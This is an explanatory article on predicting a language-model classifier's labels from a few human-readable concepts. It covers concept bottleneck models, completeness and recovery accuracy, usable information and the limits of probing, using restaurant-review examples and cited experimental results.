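# Predicting a Language-Model Classifier's Label from a Few Human-Readable Concepts

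## What does it mean to predict a label from concepts?

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Many current classifiers are built on language models, which are neural networks that learn the regularities of language from very large collections of text. Concept-based prediction has two steps. The first records a few properties of the text that a reader could check, such as whether the reviewer liked the food. The second computes a label using only those records. If this label nearly always matches the classifier's, a few properties are enough to predict the output of a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. This agreement does not establish whether the network itself uses those properties to reach its output, which is harder to determine.

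### Two kinds of classifier

Developers turn a language model into a classifier either by fine-tuning it or by prompting it. To fine-tune a model such as BERT, they attach a small output layer (the classification head) that gives one number per label, then continue training on texts with known labels. To prompt a large general-purpose model, they describe the task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and read the label from the text it generates. Neither method has replaced the other. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models of the BERT family matched and often beat prompted ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one at judging sentiment, but most did worse than it on genre and topic.

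In both kinds, a stack of layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations. A classification head computes the label from the hidden states near the top of the stack. People cannot read the label from these numbers because, as Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) point out in *Gated Concept Adapters*, the individual coordinates of a hidden state do not correspond to stable evidence that a person could understand. Concepts are meant to replace these coordinates with something readable.

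### Concepts and their scores

A concept is a property of a text that a person can name and check. Its concept score is the number or category that records whether, or how strongly, the property is present. The running example here is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal in each rewrite and keeping the rest the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then scored the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and gave the whole review one to five stars.

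Human scores are expensive, so researchers often have a language model do the scoring. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) uses two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, to mark each review 1 or 0 for good food, good ambiance, good service and good noise. These scores are coarser than the crowdworkers' because a review that complains about the waiter and one that doesn't mention the waiter both get 0 for good service. Machine scores also contain mistakes. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's three-way scores on these four concepts with human scores and found that the two agreed on 69 to 79 percent of texts, depending on the concept.

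### One review through the pipeline

A function g turns the text x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x), and a second function f, the label predictor, turns those scores into a label, y = f(c). Researchers usually keep f simple so that a person can see how much each concept affects the label.

A toy review in the CEBaB paper reads, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." We can score each concept +1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for unknown. The label predictor here is a logistic regression. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the products and a constant (zero in this example), and converts the sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

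| Concept | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Service | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ambiance | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +1.7 |

A sum of 1.7 gives a probability of 0.85 that the review is positive, so the predicted label is "positive". Crowdworkers gave this review four stars. The weights are invented, but their relative sizes follow the data. Among the rewritten reviews, changing what the review says about the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

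We can change one score at a time. If the waiter is friendly, the sum rises to 3.7 and the probability to 0.98. If the lobster is terrible and the waiter is still rude, the sum falls to −1.9 and the probability to 0.13, so the label flips to "negative". Deliberately changing a concept to see how the output responds is called an intervention. These two interventions change the scores, while the crowdworkers' rewrites change the text. A researcher can also intervene on a model's activations.

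The label predictor's only input is the four scores, so it can't use the word "lobster" or any other detail of the review. Two reviews with the same scores get the same label, even if one of them also contains a complaint about the bill.

The scores in the table are hard scores, meaning yes/no or category values. Soft scores are continuous. If g puts 95 percent on "negative" and 5 percent on "positive" for service, a soft version of the score is −0.9 instead of −1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard bottleneck as one that converts the probabilities into definite values before passing them to f, and a soft bottleneck as one that passes them on unchanged. Soft scores preserve g's uncertainty, but they may also contain information about the label that the concept itself does not. The same paper measures this extra information as the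 mutual information between the label and the soft score, given the hard score. This is the amount by which knowing the soft score reduces uncertainty about the label when the hard score is already known, and it is zero if the soft score adds no information about the label.

In practice, a program fits the weights to labelled texts and then tests them on held-out texts. If the dataset is small, cross-validation allows every text to be used for both fitting and testing. The program splits the dataset into, say, five parts, fits the weights on four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The predictability accuracy is the share of held-out texts whose label f predicts correctly from the scores alone. A prediction can count as correct by matching either the dataset's correct answer (the true label) or the language model's answer (the model label),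 so this accuracy has more than one version.

### Built into the classifier, or fitted afterwards

In a concept bottleneck model, the pipeline is itself the classifier. Tan and colleagues built one by adding a small layer to BERT and similar models that reduces the hidden representation to one unit per concept. The final layer receives only those units, so changing the value of the service unit changes the output as long as service has any weight. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds the same kind of layer to larger language models and extends the approach from classification to text generation. It contrasts this design with the earlier Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 scores the concepts and a linear predictor computes the label from those scores. Text Bottleneck Models need several GPT-4 queries per text, which in practice limited them to samples of 250.

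The gated adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues loosen the scheme somewhat, because nobody specifies the concepts beforehand. Small modules extract low-dimensional summaries from several layers of the network, and the label still depends on these summaries, which serve as the bottleneck. Training determines what each dimension responds to. Each dimension is then named based on the phrases that activate it most, and somebody has to check whether the name is accurate.

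The other arrangement leaves an existing classifier unchanged. A researcher collects its answers on many texts, scores the same texts on some concepts, and fits a label predictor to reproduce the answers from those scores. The S-Learner, one of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, does this with a logistic regression from the four concepts to a sentiment classifier's output. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did something similar for prompted models. They collected three language models' judgments of which response was better in more than 27,000 pairs, and compared ways of finding concepts that predict those judgments.

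An imitation like this can be very accurate and still reveal little about how BERT works. Suppose BERT and the logistic regression both label the lobster review "positive". BERT computed its label from the text in its own way, and the match does not show that the rude waiter affected that label. The imitation's weights can also differ from those of a predictor of the true labels. In a fine-tuned BERT that Abraham and colleagues examined, changing service from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, compared with 0.98 in the crowdworkers' ratings. A label predictor fitted to that model's answers would probably give service more weight than one fitted to the crowdworkers' ratings.

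Post-hoc concept bottleneck models fall between the two arrangements. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze an already trained image network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in the network's activations. The direction at right angles to that boundary represents the concept, and an image's score is how far its activations extend along that direction. A linear predictor with few non-zero weights then computes the label from these scores. It is trained on the true labels rather than to imitate the original network, so the result is a new classifier that uses the old network's activations. The method also allows a second predictor that uses the activations directly to make up for missing concepts, but the label then no longer depends on the concepts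 alone. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding the second predictor raised accuracy from 52 to 68 percent, close to the original network's 70.

The boundary in this method is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples of its concept, which are rarely available for the task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the two usual substitutes, a separate dataset with concept labels or labels from a vision-language model, and show that with either one the score can measure something other than the concept it is named after. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a network that learns to represent activations with a few features from a large dictionary, and people or another language model then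 try to name the features. Wedgwood and colleagues found that methods of this kind recovered more interpretable features than the alternatives and predicted the judges' decisions about as well.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A built-in bottleneck has two parts to train, g and f, and the training data must include concept scores as well as texts and labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out three ways to train g and f that later work has kept.

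In independent training, g learns to predict the human scores from the text, f learns to predict the label from the human scores, and the two are combined only at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says this scheme keeps the concepts closest to what people mean by them. The scheme's weakness is that f is trained on correct scores but is then applied to g's predictions, which contain mistakes.

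Sequential training removes the mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's output. If g often misreads sarcasm about waiters, f can learn to give service less weight.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once, to minimise a single sum:

label error + λ × concept error

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose "service" unit can represent anything. As λ grows towards infinity, the scheme approaches sequential training. At values in between, the service score can depart from its human meaning where doing so improves label prediction. Tan and colleagues compared the schemes on language models and made joint training their default because it gave the best results for both labels and concepts.

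### The first tests: knees and birds

The idea of predicting concepts first is older than these models. Koh and colleagues cite face- and animal-recognition systems from 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. They contributed a method that works on almost any network. It resizes one layer to one unit per concept and adds a penalty for wrong concept values. They also carefully tested how this affects accuracy.

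They tested it on two image tasks. The first was grading the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 X-ray examples and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was distinguishing 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard model in the table is the same kind of network trained without concepts.

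| Model | X-ray error, in grades (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays and may have improved it slightly, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. The X-ray task was a favorable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The loss can be much larger when the concept list is less complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, on a version of an animal-recognition dataset with an incomplete concept set, adding a path around the concepts raised accuracy by more than 23 points over two strict bottlenecks.

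Koh and colleagues also checked whether the standard networks encoded the concepts anyway. Linear probes recovered them, but got 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models.

The larger gain came from correcting concepts by hand. In the lobster example, a reader would notice that g has scored the service as positive and change the score to −1. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when all ten were corrected, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from correct scores.

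Corrections also helped with the birds, though a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call this result optimistic. They had set each attribute by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A corrected wing colour is therefore partly a hint about the species. In a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, the scores differed so much from the real concepts that replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

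## What does the accuracy of such a prediction measure?

Prediction accuracy measures different things depending on which label the predictor has to match. Accuracy on the true label measures how informative the concepts are about the task, for example whether someone who knew only the four scores of a restaurant review could tell if the customer was happy. Accuracy on the model's label measures how well a predictor can use the concepts to reproduce one particular classifier's labels, including its mistakes.

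### True labels and model labels

Suppose a badly trained classifier calls every long review negative and every short one positive. The table describes 100 invented reviews.

| Praises the food | Length | Number of reviews | True label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short | 30 | Positive | Positive |
| Yes | Long | 20 | Positive | Negative |
| No | Short | 20 | Negative | Positive |
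| No | Long | 30 | Negative | Negative |

A predictor that uses only whether the review praises the food can get all 100 true labels right, but it imitates this classifier poorly, matching it on just 60 reviews. A predictor that uses only the review's length matches the classifier on all 100, even though it gets only 60 true labels right.

For any one predictor, the gap between the two accuracies can't be larger than the classifier's error rate, because the true label and the model label differ only where the classifier is wrong. Here the classifier is wrong on 40 reviews and the gap is 40 points. If a classifier is 95 percent accurate, the gap is at most five points. A label predictor fitted to the true labels will then look like a good imitation of the classifier even if the two work in completely different ways. The texts that the classifier gets wrong are more revealing because, when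 there are only two labels, a prediction on one of those texts can't match both the true label and the model label.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations of a model should use the labels the model assigns. For example, if a model decides on loans, whether a borrower later repays is irrelevant to how much the borrower's profession influenced the decision.

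They also compared a logistic regression with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on a set of photographs with 64 human-scored concepts. Both models predicted the true labels with 87 percent accuracy, but they differed in ways that this figure does not measure. The forest's "cat" label was more strongly associated with tails, torsos and legs, and the regression's with eyes. The forest also linked leather to chairs more strongly than the regression did, and this stronger link did not fit the true labels.

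### Completeness and recovery accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a model's performance a set of concepts can account for. They split the network in two. The lower part turns the text into activations, and the upper part, h, turns the activations into a label. Each concept is a direction in the activations, scored much as in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. A mapping g turns the scores back into a full set of activations, from which h computes a label as usual. The completeness score is

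completeness = (A_concepts − a) / (A_model − a)

A_concepts is the best accuracy any choice of g can reach, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A completeness of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a completeness of 1 means that they are enough to match the model's accuracy. For example, four concepts found in a film-review classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 had a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 0.5, the concepts alone reached an accuracy of about 0.89.

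The completeness score rests on the assumption that a complete set of concept scores is a sufficient statistic for the model's output, meaning that some g can reproduce the model's answers from those scores alone. But both accuracies in the formula use true labels, so a completeness score of 1 doesn't guarantee that g and the model give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate on a two-label task can make their mistakes on different texts and disagree on 20 percent of them. The completeness score can also exceed 1. If praise for the food could be read from the activations of the length-based classifier above, that concept's completeness would be (1 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 5, although the classifier ignores food.

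Feng and colleagues remove this problem by replacing the true label with the model's label. A_model then becomes 1, because the model's labels are compared with themselves, and the score depends only on how often predictions from the concepts match the model's label.

Recovery accuracy also uses the model label. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compute it by replacing the hidden state of each test text with a reconstruction made from its concept scores:

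recovery accuracy = share of test texts where h(hidden state) and h(reconstruction) give the same label

Recovery accuracy measures how often the prediction matches the model's own label, so a model that is wrong on 40 percent of texts can still have a recovery accuracy of 100 percent. The measure does not correct for guessing, and it considers only the top label. If the reconstruction lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.51, the text still counts as recovered.

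It also assumes that h works normally on reconstructed hidden states, which can differ from any it received in training. This assumption can fail, as the results for T5 suggest. T5 is a language model that answers by generating words from a vocabulary of 32,128. It was difficult to reconstruct, and some methods had a recovery accuracy of 0 percent. That is far below guessing, so the likely cause is a broken reconstruction rather than a lack of information in the concepts.

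### The information condition

Completeness can also be defined without any label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the task label, X is the input text and C is the set of true concept values. The left side is the information the whole text adds about the label for someone who already knows the concepts.

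Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most concept-based models rest on the unstated assumption that this condition holds, and that real datasets usually violate it. Scoring many concepts for every example is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Without a concept for scales, for instance, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles. The restaurant data has a similar gap because no concept covers the complaint about the bill.

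The condition I(Y; X | C) = 0 implies different things about accuracy for the true label and the model's label. When Y is the true label, the condition can hold even if accuracy is well below 100 percent. Two customers may write the same sentence and give different numbers of stars, so neither the text nor the concepts can determine the rating. A deterministic classifier, however, always gives the same label to the same text. When Y is the model's label, I(Y; X | C) therefore equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the concepts. It is zero only if every combination of concept values always goes with a single model label, in which case the best possible predictor would be 100 percent accurate.

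For true labels, the condition is also stricter than a completeness of 1, because extra information improves accuracy only when it changes the best guess. Suppose 90 percent of reviews that praise the food are positive. Half of the reviews that praise the food also mention a plan to return, and 95 percent of that half are positive, compared with 85 percent of the other half. The best guess is "positive" in both halves, so knowing about the plan doesn't improve accuracy. It does change the probability, so the text contains information about the label beyond the concept.

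### The exact answer for one concept

For a single yes/no concept and a model with two labels, Feng and colleagues derive the best possible accuracy exactly. Let c be +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let m be +1 if the model's label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". For each value of c, the best choice is whichever label the model gives more often, so the best accuracy is

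S = max[P(c = 1, m = 1), P(c = 1, m = −1)] + max[P(c = −1, m = 1), P(c = −1, m = −1)]

Suppose a concept is present in 40 percent of texts, and the model labels 90 percent of those texts "positive" and 20 percent of the rest.

| Concept | Model label positive | Model label negative | Best guess | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (0.40 of texts) | 0.36 | 0.04 | Positive | 0.36 |
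| Absent (0.60 of texts) | 0.12 | 0.48 | Negative | 0.48 |
| All texts | 0.48 | 0.52 | | 0.84 |

Predicting the classifier's label from the concept gives an accuracy of 0.84. Always guessing "negative", the more common label, gives 0.52, so knowing the concept adds 32 percentage points.

The theorem expresses the same result through averages. If a share p of a group is positive, the average of m in that group is 2p − 1, and the larger of p and 1 − p equals (1 + |2p − 1|) / 2. Weighting the groups by their size gives

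S = 1/2 + 1/2 × [ |E(m | c = 1)| × P(c = 1) + |E(m | c = −1)| × P(c = −1) ]

In the example, the two averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so S = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84.

The network's upper layers no longer appear in this formula. Since g can be any function, it can always output activations for which h gives the desired label, as long as h gives each label for some activations. The best accuracy then depends only on how often each concept value and each label occur together. Feng and colleagues treat this as a practical advantage because a researcher can compute the score by counting, without training g. In this case, then, passing the concept values through the model's own upper layers doesn't make the score any more informative about how the model works.

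A concept can be strongly related to the label without making the prediction more accurate. Suppose 40 percent of texts contain the concept, and the model calls 95 percent of those texts positive and 60 percent of the others. The best guess is "positive" whether or not a text contains the concept, so the accuracy is 0.74, the same as for always guessing "positive".

This score measures how sufficient the concept's value is for the label. Feng and colleagues contrast it with an older measure, TCAV, which tests how sensitive a label is to a concept's direction in the activations. They show that, under certain assumptions, TCAV measures how necessary the concept is. Belonging to the cat family, for example, is necessary for being a Persian cat but far from sufficient. In the worked example, 90 percent of the texts with the concept are positive (sufficiency), and 75 percent of the positive texts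 have the concept (necessity).

### The choice of label predictor

With several concepts, the accuracy also depends on the kind of label predictor. Suppose a classifier labels a review "mixed" if exactly one of the food and the service is good, and "consistent" otherwise. Good food and good service each occur in half of the reviews, independently.

| Food good | Service good | Share of reviews | Model label |
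|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | Consistent |
| Yes | No | 25% | Mixed |
| No | Yes | 25% | Mixed |
| No | No | 25% | Consistent |

This is the exclusive-or rule. A lookup table with one entry for each combination gets every label right, but a logistic regression on the two scores does no better than guessing. Half of the reviews with good food are mixed, and so are half of those with bad food, so the food score alone doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of the service score. With enough data, the regression's weights approach zero and its predicted probability approaches 0.5 for every review. In a finite sample, the weights are slightly off zero and the accuracy varies by chance around 50 percent. A linear boundary can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 percent. If we add a third score that is 1 only when both food and service are good, the regression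 can reach 100 percent.

Yeh and colleagues apply the same rule to any number of concepts, so the label depends on whether an odd number of them is present. All the concepts together have a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one reduces it to 0, no matter how good the label predictor is. A researcher who tested four of five such concepts would find no predictive value in them, although the model needs all four.

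Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure that takes the predictor into account. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information in the concepts as

I_V(C → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | C)

H_V(Y | C) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve using the concepts, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without them. In the exclusive-or example, the penalty without the concepts is 1 bit. A lookup table reduces it to 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. A logistic regression leaves it at 1 bit, so the usable information is 0. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

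Xu and colleagues compare this to an intercepted coded message. In standard information theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decoding the message makes the information usable, much as the extra "both good" score does for the regression. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a network's activations may contain a lot of information about a label but, if they encode it in a highly nonlinear way, very little that a restricted predictor can use.

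Enlarging the family of predictors can raise the best possible accuracy but cannot lower it, so definitions of completeness use the best g. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the top of the formula as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that receives only the concept scores. In practice, they use a flexible type of classifier, such as a neural network, in place of the best possible one and estimate its accuracy on validation texts. The 2019 experiments used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for g. A logistic regression would be easier to read but could give a lower score for the same concepts.

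### Class balance, number of concepts and sample size

Accuracy can be high simply because one label is common. In the worked example, the concept occurs in 75 percent of positive texts and about 8 percent of negative ones. Suppose those rates stay the same, but the model now labels 90 percent of texts positive. A text that lacks the concept is now more likely to be positive than negative, so the best predictor predicts "positive" whether or not the concept is present. Its accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.84 in the original example.

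Subtracting chance solves this problem only if "chance" means the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. If a researcher set a to 0.5 in this example, a predictor that does not use the concept would have a completeness of (0.90 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 on model labels.

Accuracy also tends to rise with the number of concepts. The best possible accuracy can't fall when a concept is added, because the predictor can ignore it. Four concepts with three values each, as in the restaurant data, allow 81 combinations, so a predictor can distinguish at most 81 groups of reviews. Ten yes/no concepts allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, enough that most texts in a typical dataset could each have their own. In tests with 3 to 100 concepts, Zhao and colleagues found that larger sets generally gave higher recovery accuracy, though they warn that too many concepts add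 noise to training. An accuracy of 90 percent is therefore a much stronger result with four concepts than with a hundred.

Having many combinations makes accuracy especially misleading if the predictor is scored on the texts used to fit it. Suppose 1,000 texts have ten yes/no concepts set at random and labels decided by coin flips. A lookup table that stores the more common label for each combination would get about 84 percent of those texts right, because most combinations contain only one or two texts. The informative concept in the worked example has the same accuracy. On new texts, the table would be right half the time.

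Testing on held-out texts removes this illusion, but the sizes of the test and training sets still matter. The test set has to be large enough for a precise estimate. With 250 test texts, a measured accuracy of 0.84 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and with 2,500, about 1.4 points. The training set has to be large enough for the predictor to come close to its best possible accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information that grows with the complexity of the predictor family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A complex family may overfit a small sample, while a very simple one may miss the relationship. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the same concern about probes, because larger ones need more training data and may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what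 the activations make easy to read.

### From accuracy to the inside of the model

A held-out accuracy well above that of always guessing the more common label shows that the concept scores contain information about the label that this predictor can use. It doesn't show that the classifier stores the concepts, since the classifier has no part in producing the scores when people or another language model score the text. In the first table, praise for the food matched the length-based classifier's label on 60 of 100 reviews. If happy customers nearly always wrote short reviews and unhappy ones long reviews, it might match on 90, and the classifier would still be responding only to length.

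Probes do use the model's activations, but their accuracy also depends on what the probe can learn. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network. For this reason, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, suggests measuring a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy to find out how easily a property can be extracted.

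Asking a language model to name the concept does not fully reveal what produced its predictions either. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models inferred a concept from a few worked examples and applied it to new cases with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. Applying the concept as the models stated it to the same cases gave an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.63. The models did substantially better when given the correct concept, so a general difficulty in applying explicit concepts does not explain the difference.

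Even a property that the activations clearly encode may play no part in the model's answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose the answer. A probe could still read tense from one of the networks trained on this version with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was almost the same for a network trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

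Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a network of the same type that started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy was only 61 percent. These networks were much smaller and simpler than current language models, but the problem is probably at least as serious today, since a current model starts any classification task with far more information from pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, likewise warns that probing alone can't show whether a model depends on the information a probe finds.

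Recovery accuracy has the same limitation, even though computing it involves running the model's own upper layers. In one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, ten directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, preserved 99.8 percent of a fine-tuned BERT's labels on news articles, yet removing one direction at a time hardly changed the output.

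## How well do concepts read from the text predict the label?

A person or a language model can score the concepts from the text alone, without access to the classifier's activations. Label predictors built on these scores usually come within a few percentage points of an unrestricted model's accuracy on true labels, and occasionally match it. More recent work uses the same approach to predict the verdicts of language models that judge other models' answers, so accuracy there is measured against a model's labels rather than the true ones.

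Four methods that predict true labels differ mainly in where their concepts and scores come from and in how many concepts they use. Tan and colleagues combined concepts from people with concepts from ChatGPT. Text Bottleneck Models (Ludan and colleagues, 2023) get both the concepts and the scores from a language model. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* uses hundreds of concepts, while *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) searches for a very small set.

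| Method | Who proposes concepts | Who scores the texts | Number of concepts | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's bottleneck models | People, then ChatGPT | People and ChatGPT in training; a fine-tuned network on new texts | Four, plus ChatGPT's additions | Linear layer |
| Text Bottleneck Models | A language model, in rounds | GPT-4 | Changes from round to round | Linear |
| Concept Bottleneck LLMs | ChatGPT | A sentence-embedding model in training; a fine-tuned network on new texts | 208 to 476 | Linear layer with a penalty on non-zero weights |
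| Bayesian bottlenecks | A language model, subject to a statistical check | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | Four or six in the text experiments | Logistic regression |

Tan's models and Concept Bottleneck LLMs use concept scores from people or another model only during training. For a new text, a layer of the fine-tuned network predicts the scores. This takes little compute, but the predicted scores can differ from those a reader would give.

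### Restaurant and film reviews

Tan and colleagues tested their models on the CEBaB restaurant reviews and on IMDB film reviews. People rated the acting, storyline, cinematography and emotional arousal of the films as positive, negative or unknown, the same values used for the restaurant concepts. The table gives the percentage of true labels each network predicted correctly with and without a bottleneck. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT, and the LSTM is an older and much smaller kind of network.

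| Network | Restaurants, standard | Restaurants, bottleneck | Films, standard | Films, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.6 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| BERT | 68.8 | 67.3 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| RoBERTa | 71.4 | 71.0 | 84.1 | 82.3 |

The three pretrained networks scored 0.4 to 3.1 points lower with the bottleneck. The figures for film reviews are rough because Tan and colleagues limited the set with human concept scores to 100 reviews.

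The LSTM did much better on restaurant reviews with the bottleneck, even though the bottleneck is a restriction. The bottleneck models also train on the concept scores, which the standard models don't use. For a small network with little knowledge of language, learning whether a review complains about the service apparently helps more than the restriction hurts. The larger networks get the same extra help, so their small losses probably understate how much the bottleneck itself reduces performance.

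The final layer receives soft scores that joint training has partly fitted to the label, so the 71.0 percent also doesn't measure what four three-way concepts can achieve.

Some of the loss comes from misread concepts. When Tan and colleagues corrected wrong concept values on the restaurant reviews, accuracy rose substantially, and it rose further as they corrected more concepts. Correcting values can't make up for a missing concept, so the experiment suggests that the four aspects, together with ChatGPT's additions, contain more information about the rating than the models extracted.

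Those additions came from giving ChatGPT a list of the existing concepts and asking what other features matter when judging whether a film is good. For films it suggested the soundtrack, among other things, and for restaurants the variety of the menu. ChatGPT also scored a further collection of reviews that had no human concept scores.

With more data of this kind, RoBERTa with a bottleneck fell from 71.0 to 69.9 percent on the restaurant reviews, while the standard model, which also had more reviews to learn from, rose to 73.1. The accuracy of the concept scores also fell, from 96.1 to 91.5 percent. Tan and colleagues then blended the training examples, averaging the hidden states, concept scores and labels of pairs of reviews to limit the effect of any single wrong score from ChatGPT. With blending, the bottleneck reached 72.9 percent on the restaurant reviews and 99.7 percent on the film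 reviews, where the standard model reached 99.1.

### Hundreds of concepts

In Tan's method, a person has to think of the first four concepts. Text Bottleneck Models remove that step by using a language model, which examines texts that the current predictor gets wrong and adds or revises concepts to try to correct the errors.

Having GPT-4 score every text on every concept quickly becomes expensive. DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts. Scoring them on 476 concepts, with one query for each pair of text and concept, would take about 267 million queries.

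*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* avoids the queries by using a sentence-embedding model, a network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The concept score is the dot product of two such lists, one for the concept's description and one for the text:

score of concept c on text x = E(c) · E(x)

A fine-tuned network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer then computes the label from them. Scoring all of DBpedia took about 1.6 hours, while Llama 3 8B, an open language model, took 8.8 hours to score only 1,000 texts per dataset.

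The paper compares the results with those of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. It also includes a re-run of the older approach, with Llama 3 8B filling in the scores instead of the GPT-4 or ChatGPT used in the original methods. Besides DBpedia, the datasets are film-review sentences (SST2), Yelp reviews, and news articles in four categories (AG News). All figures are percentages of true labels predicted correctly.

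| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no bottleneck | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Scores from Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Scores from embeddings | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Scores from embeddings, corrected | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

Using the uncorrected embedding scores lowered performance by one to five points. In the paper's own figures, the re-run did better than this version on three of the four datasets, although Llama had scored only 1,000 texts in each, yet the paper describes even this version as significantly better than the re-run. A language model that reads the text and answers a question about it seems to give better concept scores than a similarity measure does.

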